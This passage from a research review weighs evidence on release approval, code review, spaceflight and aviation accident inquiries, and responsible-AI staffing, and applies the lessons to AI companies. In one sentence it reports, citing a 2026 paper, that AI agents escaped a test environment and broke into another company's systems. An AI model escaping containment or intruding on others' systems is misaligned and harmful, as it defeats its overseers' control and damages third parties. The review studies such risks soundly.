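Physical distance between developers seems to have mattered much less. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, compared Vista components developed in one place with those developed across several. They found a negligible difference in failures, which became even less significant after they accounted for the number of developers. The distributed components were about as complex as the others, so Microsoft does not seem to have kept the difficult work in one place. They suggest that Vista's development process may have made up for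 the distance. If the same is true of safety staff, seating them beside developers would not achieve much by itself.

Shihab, Bird and Zimmermann (2012), in *The Effect of Branching Strategies on Software Quality*, studied another kind of separation, the use of branches, in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Large teams often work in branches, separate copies of the code that they merge later. They found higher failure rates where the branches did not match the structure of the organisation. After talking to Microsoft's developers, the researchers had expected trouble when work on one component was spread across many branches, because the pieces would be merged late and in large batches.

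### Approval from outside the team

Late, large batches are also central to the best-known research on who should approve a release. Many companies require someone outside the development team to approve significant software changes, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that considers proposed changes). DORA, the research programme on software delivery, has surveyed software staff about these approvals.

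According to DORA's *2014 State of DevOps Report*, teams that needed external approval released software more slowly. They were no faster or slower at restoring service after a failure, and the approval had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Teams performed better when they relied on peer review, in which developers on the same team check each other's work.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* similarly found that respondents whose organisation had a formal external approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that such a process was associated with lower change failure rates. It recommended peer review, along with automated tests that catch bad changes early. Peer review also satisfies a common rule in regulated industries that a second person must approve work before its release.

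Some of the delay may come from confusion about the approval process rather than from approval itself. In the 2019 survey, respondents with a clear understanding of the process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. An AI company could try for the same benefit, without reorganizing its teams, by telling developers in advance which tests a model must pass and how long the review will take.

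In the 2014 survey, a "win-win" relationship between developers and operations staff, who keep the software running after release, was one of the five best predictors of performance. This relationship is a bit like the one between developers and a safety team, because developers want to change the system and operations staff want it to stay up. But people on a successful team have less to quarrel about, so good relations could just as easily be a result of good performance as a cause of it.

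In 2019, 34% of the lowest performers spread new methods through a "centre of excellence", a central group of experts, compared with 24% of the highest performers. DORA argues that such a group becomes a bottleneck and that its members lose touch with the work they advise on. A central safety team could have both problems. However, the 10-point gap is modest, and these groups mostly taught methods rather than checking releases.

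### Why slow approval could add risk

DORA attributes the lack of benefit to developers continuing to work while they wait for approval. If a team finishes ten changes a week and the approval board meets every four weeks, the team releases 40 changes at once. If something breaks, any of the 40 could be the cause, and the developers may have forgotten the details of changes they finished up to a month earlier. Reversing the release also removes the 39 changes that worked.

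In DORA's 2019 data, more approvals went with slower delivery, larger and less frequent releases, and higher change failure rates. In its guidance on change approval, DORA warns of a vicious cycle in which a company responds to failures by adding approvals, its releases get larger, and it has more failures.

Part of this effect may come from how DORA counts failures. Harvey gives the change failure rate as the percentage of deployments that cause a failure, and a single deployment can contain many changes. If each change independently has a 1% chance of containing a fault, a deployment of one change fails 1% of the time and a deployment of 40 changes fails 33% of the time, even though the fault rate per change is the same.

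If the board catches half of the faults, the deployment of 40 changes would still fail 18% of the time. By DORA's measure, this company would look much worse than one that releases every change separately without a board, although only half as many faults would reach its users. A board could therefore catch many faults without lowering the change failure rate.

AI companies can make some changes in small batches, such as edits to a chatbot's instructions or filters. They can't do this as easily with a new model, because training changes its behaviour everywhere at once. Releasing the model to a few users first would limit the harm from a fault but would not show which part of the training had caused it.

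### Problems with the survey evidence

DORA's figures come from people's answers about their own organisations, and each survey covers a single moment. DORA recruited respondents for the 2019 survey through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledged that the sample was probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps. DevOps is an approach to software in which developers and operations staff work closely together and release small changes often. Its supporters tend to dislike approval boards, which may have influenced some of the answers.

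The finding on failures is weaker than the finding on speed. In 2014, the change failure rate was not strongly correlated with any specific practice, even automated testing, so the survey's lack of a detectable benefit from approval boards is not very informative. The 2019 figure of 2.6 is also hard to interpret, because DORA sorted respondents into performance groups using speed and stability together. The figure therefore does not show how much worse the low performers were on each.

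Failures may also be the reason for the approvals, since DORA itself observes that organisations often add them after problems with their releases. Imagine that one company's releases fail 20% of the time, so it sets up an approval board and the rate falls to 15%. A second company's rate has always been 15%, and it never needed a board. A survey would then find the same failure rate at both companies, even though the board prevented a quarter of the failures at the first.

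Like DORA, Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) found that the most effective companies had more automation and less rigid approval processes. The survey is separate from DORA's but has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect. Puppet, CircleCI and Google Cloud, which runs DORA, all sell tools for automating software releases.

Company records are better evidence than opinions. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. It found that 1.6% of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 changes that firms classed as major. Major changes generally got more scrutiny, often from a change advisory board.

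The scrutiny may still have been useful, because major changes were also more complex. The same problem affected the research on drugs approved just before a deadline. However, the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards coordinate changes instead of testing whether they are safe. Even a board that rejects nothing could do some good if developers prepare more carefully for its review.

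Firms also made about 33,000 emergency changes, for which they sped up some of the usual checks. About 1.5% of these led to a new incident, slightly less than average. The FCA points out that firms make emergency changes when something has already gone wrong, so they may record further trouble under the existing incident. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the usual checks achieve little.

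The FCA's other results support DORA on batch size but not on getting rid of formal oversight. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer and less serious incidents, as did firms whose change governance had been in place for more than a year. Old technology could explain some of this, since firms with more of it had more failed changes and were slower to adopt DevOps. The result for long-standing governance also suggests a risk for AI companies that reorganise often, although stable firms may have fewer incidents for other reasons.

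### Failures that a company cannot reverse

Most of this research concerns services that a company can repair quickly. If a bank's app breaks, the bank can usually restore the previous version, and its customers lose an hour or so. An AI company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and withdrawing a chatbot does not undo what somebody has already done with its help. Small, fast releases work well when faults are easy to reverse, but they lose that advantage when a single fault can do permanent damage.

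An average failure rate also hides rare disasters. Suppose two groups of companies each make 100,000 releases a year, 5% of which have a minor fault. Without approval boards, one release in 10,000 would also cause a disaster. If the boards in one group prevent half of these disasters, that group has about 5 a year and the other has about 10. Their overall failure rates are both still around 5%, and even someone who counted only the disasters would need several years of data to be confident of the difference.

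According to the FCA, changes to technology caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers in 2019, but 24% of those that firms classed as highly severe.

DORA advises companies to identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely than other changes, and it keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade speed against business risk. An AI company could follow this advice by using peer review and automated tests for routine updates, and separate reviewers for a new model or the publication of its weights.

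### Does more code review mean fewer defects?

DORA prefers peer review to approval boards, so it matters whether peer review prevents failures. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined this in three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They measured coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation, how much the reviewers engaged. They also counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release.

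Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases studied, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. A simpler comparison from the study's counts gives a different result.

| Release | Components with defects, all changes reviewed | Components with defects, some changes not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
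| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In the table, full review looks very useful in Qt 5.1.0, although the statistical model found no significant link there. In ITK, full review looks harmful, if anything. Unlike the model, the table does not account for differences in size and history between components, but a strong and general effect of coverage should still have been easier to see.

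Participation was more consistently linked to defects. Among components whose changes had all been reviewed, those with more changes that nobody discussed had more defects in all three releases with enough data. McIntosh and colleagues estimated that a typical component in Qt 5.0.0 would have five more defects if at least 84% of its changes had been approved only by their own authors. In Qt 5.1.0, defects were more common where reviewers had approved changes faster than 200 lines an hour. These figures include defects of all severities, counted equally.

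In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and could not confirm the result. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other variables they included. Models without review measures predicted defects at least as well as models with them. They found the same instability in data from Google's Chrome browser. The best predictors were a component's size, its earlier defects and who had written it. When they discussed this with McIntosh, he agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

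Krutauz and colleagues then modeled how all the variables relate to one another and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files with a history of defects, and that history predicted new ones, which would explain why lax review and later defects are correlated.

These data don't show that companies could stop reviewing code, because they mostly compare more review with less, rather than with none. Developers had reviewed 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0.0, and Chrome requires a review of every change. Reviewers may also spend longer on changes that worry them, which would make careful review look less effective than it is.

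The reviewers' knowledge may matter more than the amount of review. McIntosh's *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, a follow-up that added reviewers' expertise to the analysis, also linked expertise to quality. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* examined six releases of Qt and the cloud-computing system OpenStack, and found that modules were more likely to have defects after release if a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise. These studies use the same kind of data that Krutauz and colleagues found unstable, so they are suggestive at best.

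### Independent verification

Most reviewers in these code-review studies were other developers on the same project. NASA and the US military have also used independent verification and validation, in which a separate organisation checks the software.

The best evidence that independent review finds additional faults comes from cases such as the late discoveries on the Shuttle and the Space Station. But these cases don't show how often independent review prevents a failure, or whether the original engineers would have found as much with the same extra time and money. A fair test would give an independent team and an internal team equal budgets, then compare the faults each missed.

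DORA's findings do not contradict this evidence, because the two kinds of reviewer do different work. A change advisory board typically reads a request and decides whether a release can go ahead, while an independent verification team may spend months running its own tests. If boards achieve little, it could be because they see too little of the system to find its faults, rather than because they are independent. An AI company's committee that reads developers' test reports is closer to a change advisory board, even if the company calls it independent.

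Sources disagree about how close reviewers should be to the work they review. DORA's guidance says that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and the research on reviewers' expertise suggests the same. The National Research Council, by contrast, valued reviewers' fresh viewpoint. Both could be right, since a reviewer can know a system well without having built it or answering to its managers. But learning a system takes time, and the studies of ordinary software do not measure how much.

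### Reviewing AI-written code

DORA's latest research is mostly about AI tools for programmers, and its guidance on approval still relies on the 2019 survey. But AI tools affect review because they change how much there is to check. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that teams using AI now delivered software faster, unlike the year before, but their releases were still less stable. According to Google Cloud (2025), 90% of respondents used AI at work, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Google Cloud explains the instability by saying that more changes cause more failures unless a company also has strong automated tests and fast feedback. Because this is survey evidence, it doesn't prove that AI caused the instability.

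DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives companies a way to estimate whether AI tools pay for themselves. Google Cloud expects most companies to become less productive at first, partly because developers have to check much more code, an effort it calls the "verification tax". DORA describes its calculations as highly uncertain and meant to start a conversation (InfoQ, 2026).

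By October 2026, strain on reviewers was visible elsewhere too. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered research by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Teams in that research reported pressure on reviews and worries about reliability. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the music service responded to the increase by changing its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to reverse bad releases.

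A fairly small gap between the speeds of writing and reviewing code can cause a long delay. If developers using AI produce 100 changes a week and reviewers can handle 80, after ten weeks 200 changes are waiting and a new one waits two and a half weeks for review. The company can hire more reviewers, automate more checks or let reviewers look less closely. Releasing the backlog in large batches would cause the same problem that DORA attributes to approval boards, even if every reviewer belonged to the development team.

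## Accident inquiries in spaceflight, aviation and submarines

An accident inquiry examines one disaster in far more detail than software records, which cover thousands of minor failures but few disasters. Investigators question the people involved and read their memos, so they can often establish who knew about a fault, whom they told and who could have stopped the launch.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Marshall's managers answered to the Shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center, who answered to NASA headquarters.

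Thiokol's engineers knew the most about the fault. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) published a memo that one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had sent to the company's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, six months before the accident. Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a joint failed. Thiokol had also tested how well an O-ring kept contact with metal that was moving away from it. In flight, the seal had to work within a fraction of a second. In the test, the O-ring stayed in contact at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F, it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

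The evening before the launch, with a temperature of 26°F forecast, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. According to testimony to the commission, George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by this advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by keeping to its recommendation. Instead, its managers left the call to confer, and one of them asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

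In practice, Thiokol had the authority to block a launch but lacked independence. Lund testified that contractors normally had to convince Marshall they were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that the boosters would fail. He couldn't, because Boisjoly had no figures for the risk, and soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which weakened the argument that cold was to blame.

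The objection went no higher than Marshall. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's Shuttle projects, decided not to tell the program manager about it. The program manager, the launch director and the head of space flight at headquarters all testified that they had not known about it. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to take part in this argument. The commission called this a "silent safety program" and found that it had too few people and too little independence. The Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety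 staff reported to the managers responsible for getting the shuttles ready.

A different reporting line would not have fixed everything, however. In 1983, the head of safety at Johnson proposed a change that ended Marshall's duty to report flight safety problems and trends to the program manager. He later said he was trying to streamline the system. Marshall's own safety staff also missed a pattern in data they already had, because nobody had put the figures together. O-rings in the main booster joints had shown damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. In the escaped-defect model, failing to spot a visible fault like this is a low r, which independence does not necessarily raise.

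### Normalisation of deviance

Marshall did have a formal safeguard against the O-ring problem. In July 1985, after a flight in which one seal failed and its backup began to erode, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or shown to be acceptable before each flight. Mulloy waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the program manager about the constraint, but Marshall did not.

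The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought this was recklessness. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she describes choosing the accident as a typical case of misconduct, then changing her mind after reading records in the National Archives. They convinced her that the commission had misunderstood the technical language of NASA's managers, who had consistently followed the agency's procedures.

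Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how engineers came to accept O-ring damage, although the Shuttle's design allowed none. When damage first appeared, engineers examined it, calculated that the seal could survive worse, and accepted it. They then judged the next case against that precedent instead of the original design. Vaughan explains in her chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) why the warnings did not seem alarming at the time. A damaged seal was often followed by a flight with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst cases happened in such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed normal.

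Boisjoly's own testimony fits this account, since he had been comfortable flying with the joint in normal weather. Normalisation explains the years before the launch better than the final evening, when engineers objected openly and their managers overruled them. Overruled objections and normalised risks also need different remedies. A separate reporting line might have carried Boisjoly's objection to the launch director. It would have done less to address a risk that nearly everyone had sincerely accepted, unless the people receiving the reports judged the damage against the original design.

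### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) notes that the Shuttle's original requirements had prohibited the tank from shedding foam, because the heat shield was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. By 2003, managers regarded foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

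NASA had created a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the office set policy and gave advice without controlling the safety staff who did the work. The Shuttle program still largely funded the staff who checked it, in effect buying safety services from NASA's centers. Congress's auditors had criticised this kind of funding in 1990, and NASA had not changed it. One official at Johnson Space Center represented the center, the program and headquarters on safety matters, and had to give headquarters an independent assessment of work that the official was also responsible for.

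After the foam strike, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for images of the wing. Program managers refused, so the engineers were left trying to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought this reversed the proper burden of proof, as had happened before Challenger.

After the Challenger accident, getting safety staff into key meetings had seemed very important. During Columbia's final flight, they attended those meetings but were largely silent. The investigation board blamed their lack of resources and expertise independent of the program. They could either approve the engineers' analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information.

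Accounts differ on how the request for images failed. Spaceflight Now reported that Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told reporters she never received a formal request. The New York Times (2003) reported that she had heard somebody wanted images and spent much of a day trying unsuccessfully to find out who. She asked in the room where Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers seeking the images, was working. Rocha later said he regretted not speaking up at her team's meeting. NASA slides about the accident describe a second request by Rocha through another channel, which managers also refused, and confusion over which group was responsible for the issue. Part of the problem was therefore that nobody knew how a concern was supposed to reach the person who could act on it. An extra safety body could make this worse if its responsibilities overlapped with those of existing teams.

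Vaughan also found no trail of worried memos about foam from the years before Columbia, whereas there had been one about O-rings before Challenger. A better reporting line cannot help much if staff have no concerns to report.

### An independent technical authority

The board recommended that NASA establish an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, decide alone whether to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

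The power over waivers mattered because the program had issued so many. Of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers, and NASA had left more than 36% of these waivers unreviewed for ten years. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that the program had declared anomalies, so it did not show the full extent of the trend.

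In 2002, a task force had proposed a simpler plan in which an independent safety office would hold one of three "keys" to each launch, and NASA and its main contractor would hold the others. The board agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch, but it did not consider the plan perfect. Under the board's own proposal, the authority would have work to do long before launch day, so it could draw on its own analysis in an argument.

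NASA set up the authority modelled in Dulac and colleagues' simulation, but it also changed much else, so what followed is a poor test of the idea. The Shuttle did not fly again until July 2005, about two and a half years after the accident. On that flight another large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, and NASA paused flights again, according to BTW Media. A status report on SpaceRef criticises NASA for endorsing the board's recommendations before comparing them with other risks it already knew about. Spending money on the cause of the last accident leaves less for a larger risk elsewhere, and an independent safety body can make that mistake as easily as a program manager.

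### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, because a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an outside regulator, had to certify the aircraft before airlines could use it. But the FAA had delegated much of the safety analysis and certification to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who acted for the regulator.

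*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the case, drawing on a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. Boeing was under pressure from a new Airbus model, and modifying the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also let airlines avoid expensive simulator training for pilots. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

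Delegated certification let Boeing's staff, who knew the aircraft and had access to the design, start work without waiting for a government engineer to learn it. They shared these advantages with an embedded safety team, but they also shared its weakness, because their careers depended on a company that needed the approval. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's safety processes identified concerns, but that its internal culture overrode them under commercial pressure.

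Some of the FAA's own engineers, who did not work for Boeing, also raised concerns, but the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled them. Decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the agency to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. Having a separate employer protected the engineers' ability to form their own opinions, but it did not ensure that managers acted on them. An AI company's safety team could have the same problem if it reports to an executive who is formally independent of product managers but used to agreeing with them.

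The case does not show that delegation usually fails. To judge that, we would need to know how many other aircraft the FAA had certified through similar arrangements and how many of those had serious design faults.

### SUBSAFE

The US Navy started its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. The Columbia board studied the program as a successful alternative to NASA's arrangements.

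In SUBSAFE, program managers look after cost and schedule, a separate technical authority owns the safety requirements, and another organisation verifies that each submarine meets them. A program manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both of the other groups. Waivers are rare, and the program is relatively well protected from budget pressure.

The board drew a similar lesson from Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion. There, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that only watches them. This may combine knowledge with independence, because these engineers understand the design in depth but do not have to deliver it on time. Naval Reactors also encourages minority opinions, and when nobody disagrees, its managers must criticise the plan themselves. Its director serves for at least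 eight years.

By 2003, the nuclear Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record covers only reactors, while SUBSAFE deals with other dangers, mainly flooding. The Navy lost a second nuclear submarine, the Scorpion, in 1968, five years after SUBSAFE began, although it had sailed without full SUBSAFE certification.

The board did not weigh these benefits against SUBSAFE's expense or any delays it caused. Its description does show that the fleet lost some capability during the review. Existing submarines could keep operating, but the Navy limited how deep each one could go and how it could manoeuvre until it passed independent recertification. An AI company could similarly restrict a new model to a few customers, or withhold its riskier abilities, until reviewers finish.

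The board's third example is the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force, from the design requirements to a review after each flight. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with the corporation's involvement and 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures come from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and military and commercial rockets differ in many ways besides who checks them. The corporation had about 3,200 employees and was the equivalent of a $500 million enterprise, but it did much more than verify launches, so the cost of verification alone is unclear.

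### Hindsight and false alarms

Inquiries are good evidence of the order of events. Boisjoly wrote his memo before the accident, so his warning was not a product of hindsight, and Reinartz admitted that he had decided not to pass the dispute on. Interpreting such facts is harder. Vaughan worked from much the same documents as the commission, whose report had led her to expect misconduct, but she saw an honest mistake.

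The larger difficulty is that investigators study an organisation only after a disaster. NASA flew 24 Shuttle missions without losing a crew before Challenger, despite having many of the weaknesses the commission later criticised. Other organisations may have the same weaknesses and never have a serious accident. The board chose its Navy examples because they had succeeded, which creates the opposite problem. We can't estimate from either kind of case how much a given structure changes the chance of failure.

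Inquiries also seldom count false alarms. Mulloy had waived the launch constraint for six flights that came back safely before he waived it for Challenger's last flight. A safety team that enforced the constraint would have stopped all six, and each time managers could have pointed out that nothing had gone wrong on the previous flight. Likewise, foam was known to have broken off the same part of the tank six times before Columbia's last launch without causing structural damage. Both faults were real, but each had seemed harmless six times. Todd La Porte, a political scientist, argues in *NASA Cultures* that NASA fails in its mission if the Shuttle never launches, just as it does when the Shuttle has an accident.

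Whether heeding such warnings saves time depends on how long each one takes to resolve. If NASA had stopped flying for three months after each of the six earlier losses of foam, it would have lost 18 months, less than the two and a half years it lost after the accident. Six-month pauses would have taken three years, and the argument for them would have rested on the lives saved rather than the schedule.

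Teams can also respond to a safety concern with a short delay instead of a full stop. On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol first suggested waiting until at least noon the next day, when it would be warmer. By the evening the company was proposing a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, and Mulloy reportedly complained that NASA would be unable to launch until April. The argument was now about a rule for every winter launch, not a delay of some hours. Safety staff might meet less resistance if they separate decisions about a single release from decisions about general policy.

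### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

In a paper published in September 2026, Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and look for each of them at AI companies.

| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence offered for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines shift the burden of proof to people who urge caution | Competition between companies, and between the US and China |
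| False assurance from success | People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Reliance on benchmark scores and on earlier releases that caused no obvious harm |
| Structural secrecy | Division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them | Safety researchers who resigned and said that products came first |
| Weakening independent oversight | Checkers and companies become less adversarial | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

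The paper also mentions an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

Some of this evidence is solid, since AI companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft. But this describes how the companies are organised now, whereas drift is a change over time. Showing drift requires a standard, departures from it, and a record of people accepting each departure. Vaughan had all three for the O-rings, because the design allowed no erosion and engineers measured the erosion after flights.

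Other evidence is weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite four works to support their claim that people who urge caution at AI companies now have to prove their case. Three of the works date from 2014 to 2018 and discuss races to develop AI in general, so they can't show how companies decide on releases today. The resignations are first-hand evidence, but people who leave in protest are more likely than those who stay to think that standards have fallen.

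The commission found that before Challenger, NASA had a demanding flight schedule, confidence from earlier flights, managers who did not hear about known problems, and safety staff who worked for the people they checked. These findings contradict Barkett and colleagues' further suggestion that AI companies are in a worse position because mechanisms that appeared separately in the older cases now appear together.

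The paper's argument therefore rests mostly on similarities between AI companies and the organizations involved in past accidents. The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts could describe companies learning under difficult conditions. It also notes that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that an O-ring is easier to inspect than an AI model.

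Barkett and colleagues base their recommendations closely on the accidents. They argue that safety staff should have a reporting line insulated from release deadlines, and the power to delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Anyone who objects on safety grounds should get a written answer, and the objection should also go to someone outside that management chain. Companies should release models in stages and require evidence of safety before each new stage, rather than continuing until there is evidence of danger. Outside evaluators should have access and funding that do not depend on the developer, and staff should be able to report incidents anonymously, as in aviation. These proposals would have given Thiokol's engineers a better chance of being heard. Barkett and colleagues do not estimate how long the proposals would delay releases, or how often the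 delays would be unnecessary.

They do propose a way to test for drift. AI companies publish successive versions of their safety policies, and researchers could record whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser and what had happened just before it. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings, whereas if standards are slipping, the rules should loosen after competitors' moves. The two may be hard to tell apart, because a rival's new model often brings both competitive pressure and new information about risk. Researchers would also need to see the exceptions that companies grant, which are usually private. For example, Marshall's launch constraint formally stayed in force until the day of the accident, and only the waivers showed that it was no longer restricting launches.

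## Interviews and surveys of staff at technology companies

Researchers have also questioned staff at technology companies about ordinary product launches. Most of the people they interviewed work on "responsible AI", the usual company term for making AI systems fairer, safer, more private or easier to explain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of this work.

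The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed research published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered evidence from people in industry. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some papers combined methods. Only two ran controlled experiments.

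This research is therefore much better evidence of how staff experience their work than of whether one structure outperforms another. It also leans towards the United States. By one count in the review, 130 of the 161 papers included American participants, although another passage puts the US share at 38%. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

### Time, staff and launch dates

In more than 120 of the papers, Deng and colleagues found reports that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to work within product teams' timetables and budgets, which sometimes left time for only superficial bias tests. Company leaders often resisted when this work would cost money or delay a launch. Senior staff also tended to hire for product and model development instead, and companies assigned most of their engineers to building models, which left few to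 test them.

Researchers in this field often find participants through their own contacts, so several of these 120 papers may describe the same few teams. The figure shows that the complaint is common among people who do this work, but it does not measure how often companies rush a review.

Conditions seem to have improved somewhat. Earlier studies mostly described individuals who improvised tests on their own initiative. Since 2023, more studies have described dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and written policies. Startups had more trouble than large companies finding time for this work.

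### Working without authority

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Interviewees said progress depended on personal relationships and seniority, and that it was often unclear whose job the work was. The work went better where the company had review boards, a way to take problems to management, and processes that held teams to their commitments.

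Even staff with official roles often lacked authority. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff had to persuade them. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. Another described having to contact engineers often enough to get answers but not so often as to annoy them.

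Relying on persuasion also led the ethics staff to work most closely with interested product teams and sometimes give up on the others. Suppose 40% of product teams welcome an ethics team, which finds every fault in their products and gets 80% of those faults fixed. If the other teams' products have just as many faults on average, the company fixes only 32% of all faults, even though the ethics team records a success rate of 80%.

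For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US companies. They found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement rarely interfered with a product team's plans, while a fix might remove a feature or delay a launch. One scientist joined a major project three months before its release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

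Some staff relied on the authority of colleagues elsewhere in the company. A data scientist in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023) struggled to get product teams to use a checklist for racial bias, and so worked with the privacy team, whose questionnaire every product team had to complete before a launch. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives.

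But relying on the law also limited the work. A product manager on an ethics team said that if a fairness problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Ethics staff sometimes narrowed their requests because they expected product teams to refuse, and a count of rejected recommendations would not include what they left out.

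At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups recommended an absolute veto over AI systems. The participants had chosen to attend and were already interested in responsible AI, so their recommendation is weak evidence that a veto would work. Deng and colleagues report that formal review boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, which leaves few examples to study.

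### Embedded and central roles

Some of the ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied were part of product or engineering divisions. This gave them more information about upcoming products, so they could plan their work around the riskiest ones. An interviewee from a team with no product of its own described having to find products to work on.

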